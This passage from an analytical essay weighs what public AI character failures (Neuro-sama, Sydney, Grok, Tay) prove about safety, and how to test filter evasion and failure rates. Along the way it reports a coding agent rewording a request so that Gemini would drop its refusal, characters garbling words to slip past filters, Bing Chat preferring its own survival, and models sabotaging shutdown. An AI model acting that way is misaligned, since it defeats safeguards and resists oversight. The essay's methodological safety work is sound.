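A character can misbehave without anyone provoking it. Larry's routine aired because Mismatch had not connected the moderation service, but even a working filter will eventually miss something if a character talks for long enough. Filters may be particularly weak against unprovoked misbehaviour because they are trained on few examples of it. In the collection that Li and colleagues built to train and test their filter, only 160 of 12,837 harmful replies answered a harmless prompt. The unsafe replies in StreamGuard's training data also came from unsafe prompts. High scores on such data may not predict how well a filter would catch a chatbot insulting someone who asked for cinema times.

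The claim that a character evades its own filter is much harder to test. Viewers have reported Neuro-sama garbling or misspelling words to get past its restrictions. Hu and Freeman count such behaviour as "boundary-pushing" if it appears "spontaneous and intentional to viewers", so the praise they counted for it reflects viewers' impressions rather than what the model was doing.

A filter can by itself make a character seem to have learnt to evade it. Suppose Pim's model writes a barred word 100 times in a month and garbles it twice by chance. The filter blocks the 98 clear versions and misses the two garbled ones. Only the garbled versions reach viewers, so Pim seems to have learnt to disguise the word, even if the model garbles other words just as often.

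Changes to the software could also look like evasion. A swear word may get through only because Vedal has switched a filter off. One viewer quoted by Hu and Freeman thought the filter had worked less well as Neuro-sama became more complex. A more capable model can express the same idea in more ways, so an unchanged filter would probably miss more of the lines it was meant to block, even without deliberate evasion.

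Training could produce something closer to real evasion. If Vedal chose funny moments from past streams as training data, he might include lines that had got past the filter. Fine-tuning on them would make similar lines more likely. The model would then be better at getting past the filter, although neither Vedal nor the model had planned it. It is not known whether he trains it this way.

### Evidence that would show intent

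Showing intent would require evidence that the model changed its wording because of the filter. Investigators would need the context, the model version, the unfiltered text of every line, the filter's decision and the rule that triggered it, and a log of when Vedal changed a setting or pressed mute. If nothing in the context or the model's training indicated that a filter existed, a disguised word was very probably an accident.

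Researchers could then replay the same scene with and without a notice that the filter had blocked the last line. Another version could use a notice that the filter bars a harmless word, such as "banana". A model that began disguising "banana" would be responding to the supposed filter, since it has no other reason to garble that word. Researchers would have to repeat each version many times, because a single case would be weak evidence.

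Researchers could strengthen the case by looking for a feature in the model's activations that becomes active just before a disguised word, then weakening it, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona". If the disguises disappeared while ordinary spelling mistakes continued, that feature would probably be part of the cause. Even then, the model might be avoiding the filter only because its persona is a rebellious teenager. The reason matters for how to retrain the model, but it doesn't change whether the barred line reaches the audience.

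The necessary records are easy to lose. OpenAI notes in its guide that interrupted replies do not keep a final transcript. A developer who relied on that history alone could lose the full text of the lines that the filter or a moderator had stopped. Outsiders don't know whether Vedal keeps Neuro-sama's blocked lines.

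## How much such cases are worth as safety evidence

Some people see Sydney and MechaHitler as early signs that developers can't control their AI systems, and others see them as anecdotes that spread because they were shocking. Both sides have a point, because a genuine clip proves that a character can produce something vile but gives almost no idea of how often that happens.

### What a single episode can prove

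If a company promises that its character will never deny the Holocaust, one denial proves the company wrong, however many harmless lines it also produced. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". They searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that seemed to be scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers don't want). They counted 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a coding agent prompted another model, Gemini, to transcribe a video. When Gemini refused, the agent reworded the request as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

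Experiments can also prove that a failure is possible, but critics may object that the researchers built the situation to produce it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The objection doesn't apply to the conversation in which a user asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing, because nobody designed that situation to produce a failure.

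A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test of AI agents, warns that this could make the results look better or worse. Conversations with real users reduce this problem but don't remove it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found transcripts in which Gemini, in its written reasoning, treated an apparently ordinary user as a tester.

Real users also try things that testers don't, because testers usually work from a list of known dangers. Users ask about film times and talk about their grudges, marriages and bad nights. They can find a fault early, as people in India did when they complained about Sydney before Bing Chat's launch. But testers sometimes notice a problem first. OpenAI's own testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, and managers overruled them.

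### Rare failures and long exposure

Some failures are so rare that only a long time on air is likely to reveal them. Suppose Pim, the imaginary quiz host, is live for 12 hours a week and speaks five lines a minute. That makes 187,200 lines a year. If one line in 10,000 is hateful, Pim will produce about 19 a year, or roughly one every three weeks.

Now suppose Pim's owners try 3,000 prompts before launch, and each has the same one-in-10,000 chance of producing a hateful line. The chance that they see none is:

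(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The test would therefore miss the fault about 74% of the time. The owners would need about 30,000 prompts to cut that to 5%. Finding no failures in 3,000 prompts is strong evidence only against failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate Pim would fail 187 times a year.

Real tests don't randomly sample what viewers will type. Testers might find the fault in an afternoon if they deliberately attack Pim, or never find it if they don't mention the subject that triggers it. Failures also tend to cluster, because one cruel joke in the context makes another more likely. Pim's 19 hateful lines might all come on three evenings. If every test prompt started with an empty context, the owners could run millions and still miss a fault that takes an hour to build up.

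Developers can now generate 30,000 prompts cheaply, so public use no longer has a great advantage in the number of lines it produces. The variety of real people and the length of their conversations are harder to imitate.

### Why a clip can't give a failure rate

Suppose a viewer posts a clip of Pim saying something hateful, and nobody outside the company knows the failure rate. Assume for simplicity that someone posts at least one clip in any year when Pim fails. The table compares three possible failure rates.

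| Failure rate | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,872 | Almost 100% |

The worst version of Pim fails a thousand times as often as the best, but a clip is only about 1.2 times as likely to appear (1 ÷ 0.85). Someone who thought the two failure rates equally likely before seeing the clip should now raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 54%.

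An hour of video chosen at random would be much more useful, but hardly anyone shares an hour in which nothing went wrong. Pim speaks 300 lines in an hour. If 1 line in 100 failed, an hour would pass without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 99.7% if 1 in 100,000 did. An hour without a failure therefore favours the lower rate by about 20 to 1.

The number of clips doesn't show how often Pim fails either. Nineteen clips in a year could mean that Pim fails once in 10,000 lines and viewers share every failure, or that Pim fails once in 100 lines and viewers share only 1% of the failures.

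Selection also works across characters. If 1,000 characters were as talkative as Pim and each failed once in ten million lines, any one of them would fail about once in 53 years, but together they would supply about 19 clips a year. Someone who follows the news could easily conclude that such characters fail all the time.

Selection can also hide failures. Users may be too embarrassed to share what a companion wrote to them, and employees may not be free to share a transcript from work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of the behaviour they studied is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. Failures can therefore be heavily overrepresented among shared outputs even if most failures are never shared.

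Someone may also have edited a clip or cut out a viewer's request for exactly that performance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put more trust in links to conversations on a chatbot's own site, because users can't doctor these as they can a screenshot. Even a complete conversation usually leaves out the system prompt. And if the developer keeps the model secret, as Vedal does with Neuro-sama's, outsiders can't tell which other products might share the fault.

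### What a rising count means

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that their software flagged as possible reports of scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion of scheming doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents. However, several companies released new AI agents in those months, and the researchers accept that wider use, more capable models or changes in what people report could each have contributed.

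Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three quantities that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

They applied this reasoning to conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and someone who saw only those entries might have thought chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation.

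These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps that may behave differently. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. Still, the example shows why a denominator matters, since a chatbot can harm more people as more people use it, even if its developer has made it safer.

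Laboratory tests can't supply the missing rate. *SchemeArena* uses pressure, hints and conflicting goals to bring out bad behaviour, and warns against reading its results as rates in ordinary use.

### The role-play objection

Some people accept that the transcripts are real but deny that they reveal anything sinister about the model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. Its training data contains many stories about rejected lovers and machines that turn on people, and a conversation can lead it into either role. Bing Chat told Marvin von Hagen that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". On their view, the model wrote that line because it was continuing the kind of dialogue in which a character would say it, not because it wanted to survive.

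"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Its character may be no more settled than the object, in which case the Sydney transcripts are evidence of the characters the model could play rather than of its goals.

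Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn against taking much comfort from the idea that a chatbot is only playing a part. If it tricks someone into sending money, the victim has still lost the money. Insults and threats can also do harm either way. Grok's antisemitic posts were public and attacked real people, whatever was behind them.

The objection also has less force when a developer has trained a model to play one character nearly all the time, because that character's tendencies then determine what most users experience. If the character Pim usually plays is cruel to nervous contestants, the quiz has a safety problem, even if the same model could play a kind one.

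Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had no fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear how well the role-play comparison holds after fine-tuning. They cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some training on human ratings made models express a greater desire for self-preservation. Shanahan and colleagues would still call that role-play, but the result means developers can strengthen a role without intending to.

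The role-play account is most useful as a check on claims about motives. It also suggests a test in which Pim's owners restore the context from just before an insult and generate the next line 100 times. If two of the replies were insulting, the clip showed a rare reply. If 90 were, the model was very likely to insult someone at that point, and the owners should look for the cause in the context or the training. Viewers can't run this test because they don't have the context or the model.

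### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee whose trainers had raised her almost as their own child, learnt 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to name something new. Researchers in the field recorded the most impressive combinations but did not work out how many would occur by chance.

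Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming research, including a reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions and language that assumes intentions. They were criticising laboratory studies, but much of their criticism applies even more strongly to public characters. A popular clip, like the "water bird" anecdote, leaves out the hours of other behaviour around it, and thousands of viewers are looking for the next one. Roose asked Bing Chat to tap into its shadow self, which was a much plainer cue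 than any Nim's trainers gave. Neuro-sama's fans are fond of the character and inclined to see intention in its mistakes.

Cueing is a less serious objection here than it was to the ape research. The ape researchers wanted to show an ability, and an animal that needs cues to produce the right signs hasn't shown it. A developer wants to know whether a character is safe, and users will keep supplying cues for as long as it is public. If a chatbot threatens people only after a leading question, the cue matters for explaining the threat and estimating how often ordinary users will meet it, but it doesn't make the threat harmless.

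Another reply is that anecdotes are good enough when the worry is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but insist on checking whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and finding out which requires watching more calls. They are right that one call doesn't establish the player's character, but the opponent has still lost the point. Similarly, a single disastrous reply from a companion bot can matter whether or not it recurs.

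Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems' abilities, unlike apes', leap forward every few months, so researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a related argument, that people have used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that governments and companies may reasonably act on uncertain evidence, but nobody should describe it as settled. This seems right, because high stakes are a reason to act early on a clip but don't make it more informative.

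### What the AI Incident Database records

Much of what researchers know about public AI failures comes through the AI Incident Database. Its founders were inspired by aviation, where reports of accidents and near misses have helped make flying safer. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), editors had compiled more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 reports. To count as an incident, an event must involve an AI system and an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment.

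Editors list risks separately, as "issues", if they have not yet led to a known harm. They can also group repeats of a known incident as "variants" if they involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) explains that repeats are grouped because every full entry takes up editors' time and leads to further classification work. This is a sensible way to save labour, but the number of entries is not the number of failures, since a chatbot that gave the same dangerous answer to 10,000 people could appear once.

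*Incident 448*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Neuro-sama, is typical of how little a researcher may find. Besides one news report and the automatic labels, it has little more than a date and a one-sentence summary of three offensive remarks. It names Vedal as the alleged developer and also lists him among those harmed. It has no transcript, model name or system prompt, and no count of the lines Neuro-sama had spoken by then. The entry on Tay has 28 reports, but they aren't independent evidence because they cover the same few tweets.

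The number of articles about an incident mainly reflects press interest. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, says incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a similar database, AIAAIC, also relies mainly on news and trade media. Both can therefore easily miss technical failures that hurt nobody. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their scheming incidents in the AI Incident Database.

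Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, add that they often can't find out how many people a system harmed or whether the harm would have happened without it. Some of this information no longer exists, so even a law that forced developers to report would not recover it. Pittaras and McGregor's scheme for inferring causes, which the database uses, therefore labels each cause "known" or "potential". Journalists could usefully do the same, since the claim that trolls taught Tay its racism might not have lasted so long if it had been labelled "potential".

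The database works well as a catalogue of the kinds of failure that have happened. A developer planning a streamed character could read the entries on Tay, Neuro-sama and *Nothing, Forever* in an hour and draw up a decent list of things to test, but couldn't work out from the database which failures are most likely.

### Case reports in medicine

Medicine has long had to learn from single cases, through case reports in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient, often because it was unusual. Reporting schemes for side effects gather suspected cases from many people. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report their reactions to medicines. Its staff can't verify every report, but the reports together can reveal a problem that deserves investigation.

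A few cases can be powerful evidence when the harm is otherwise very rare. In 1961, doctors linked severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The defects were so unusual that even a small cluster was alarming. A headache after taking a pill is much weaker evidence, because headaches are common anyway. A chatbot's rude remark is also weak evidence, because any model trained on the internet will occasionally be rude. But Grok called itself MechaHitler in reply after reply, and repeating something so odd was good evidence that something specific had gone wrong.

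Doctors go beyond case reports by looking for comparison groups and grading the results. Gupta and colleagues point to GRADE, a system that separates the size of an effect from how certain researchers are about it. People who argue over AI clips often confuse the two, treating a more horrifying remark as better evidence that the character often makes such remarks.

Investigators of AI characters are worse off than doctors in some ways. Health authorities can usually estimate how many people took a drug, but companies rarely publish how many lines a character produced. A character like Neuro-sama can also change between streams, whereas a drug's ingredients stay the same from month to month.

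A developer who has saved the model and the context can replay a conversation a thousand times, with and without a suspicious instruction, and harm nobody. A doctor can't keep giving a patient a drug that may have harmed them just to see whether the reaction returns. A single AI failure could therefore lead to a firm explanation much faster than a single medical case, if the developer kept the records.

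### Matching the evidence to the claim

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects this has and why it happens. They use these distinctions to check whether a study has the kind of evidence its claim needs, not to rank studies from bad to good. Arguments about public characters usually involve five kinds of claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What public episodes usually offer |
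|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Pim can insult a contestant unprompted | One authentic output, with enough context to rule out a request | Often enough |
| Frequency | One line in 10,000 is hateful | All the outputs or a random sample, and a clear standard for judging them | Very little |
| Cause | An instruction to tease contestants led to the insult | Reruns in which only that instruction changes | A plausible guess, or the company's own account |
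| Disposition | Pim tends to be cruel to people who make mistakes | Repeated tests with different people, wordings and subjects | A reason to look |
| Transfer | Pim's next model will behave the same way | The same tests on the next model | A reason to repeat the tests |

Even in a random sample, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model outputs with different judging models and cut-off points, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Something similar probably happened with the Replika screenshots, where GPT-4o found more harm than the human coders did. A reported rate should come with the standard used to judge failures, and preferably with a check by people.

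A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Showing that a character has one takes more evidence than showing how often it fails, because frequent failures can have a trivial cause. In one experiment that Gupta and colleagues discuss, models sabotaged an instruction to shut down, which looked like a wish to survive. Later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to incentives to finish the task. The same caution applies to Bing Chat's threat to von Hagen. The chatbot gave a friendly answer when Ben Thompson asked about the same man, so it can't have had a fixed hostility towards von Hagen. It is still fairly likely that it tended to turn defensive when users challenged it, because a variety of users reported this.

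Whether lessons from old cases apply to future systems is the hardest question to judge and the most important. A lesson is more likely to apply if the cause lay in something that will outlast the software involved. Tay and Grok have almost no technology in common, but users got both, a decade apart, to publish words the users had planted. Any character that repeats strangers' text in public is vulnerable to this. People's liking for praise will also outlast GPT-4o, so any developer who trains on users' ratings should expect pressure towards flattery. By contrast, Lee Luda was offensive because of its stored messages, and that failure is no guide to a system that composes its own replies.

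More capable models may follow their developers' intentions more reliably, but they can also do more damage when they don't, especially if they can send email or spend money. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody knows how a model's tendency to misbehave changes as its abilities grow. Laboratory results give no reason to assume steady improvement, since Claude Opus 5 drifted more than the older Opus 4.1 in Ding and colleagues' test. An old model's record, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

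The evidence needed also depends on how it will be used. According to Gupta and colleagues, evidence that a behaviour occurred can be enough to justify monitoring, further study or a public warning. Restricting a product requires a stronger case that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use, though the threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. One authentic transcript of a companion encouraging suicide would justify adding a helpline message that day, because a false alarm would do very little harm, but the transcript would not be enough to claim that companion apps raise the suicide rate.

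### What a useful record would contain

A good record of an episode would let other people test the explanation instead of merely repeating it. Besides the technical details on Ezell and colleagues' list for investigators, it would contain:

- the full conversation or stream, including the time before the failure and any text the filter blocked
- the notes that the software had stored about the user or earlier streams
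- a statement of whether anyone requested or provoked the output, with the messages that show it
- the number of outputs in the same period, and how many of them someone had searched to find this one
- a random sample of ordinary outputs, judged by the same standard
- the results of replaying the context unchanged, and of replaying it without the suspected cause
- earlier complaints and testers' warnings, with the dates when the developer received them
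- a label on each part of the explanation, showing whether it is known or only suspected

Viewers could do some of this without the developer's help. Anyone with complete recordings of Neuro-sama's streams could pick 50 hours at random, count the offensive lines and publish the method. This would measure its conduct better than any collection of clips, though it would not show what the filter had blocked. Private companions are harder to study because a full record would expose the user. An independent auditor could examine the logs and publish only the counts.

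The law doesn't require most of this. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act makes providers of certain high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few leading developers and cover only events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A streamed character's remark about the Holocaust would probably fall outside all three laws, so the character's developer could keep the logs private or delete them.
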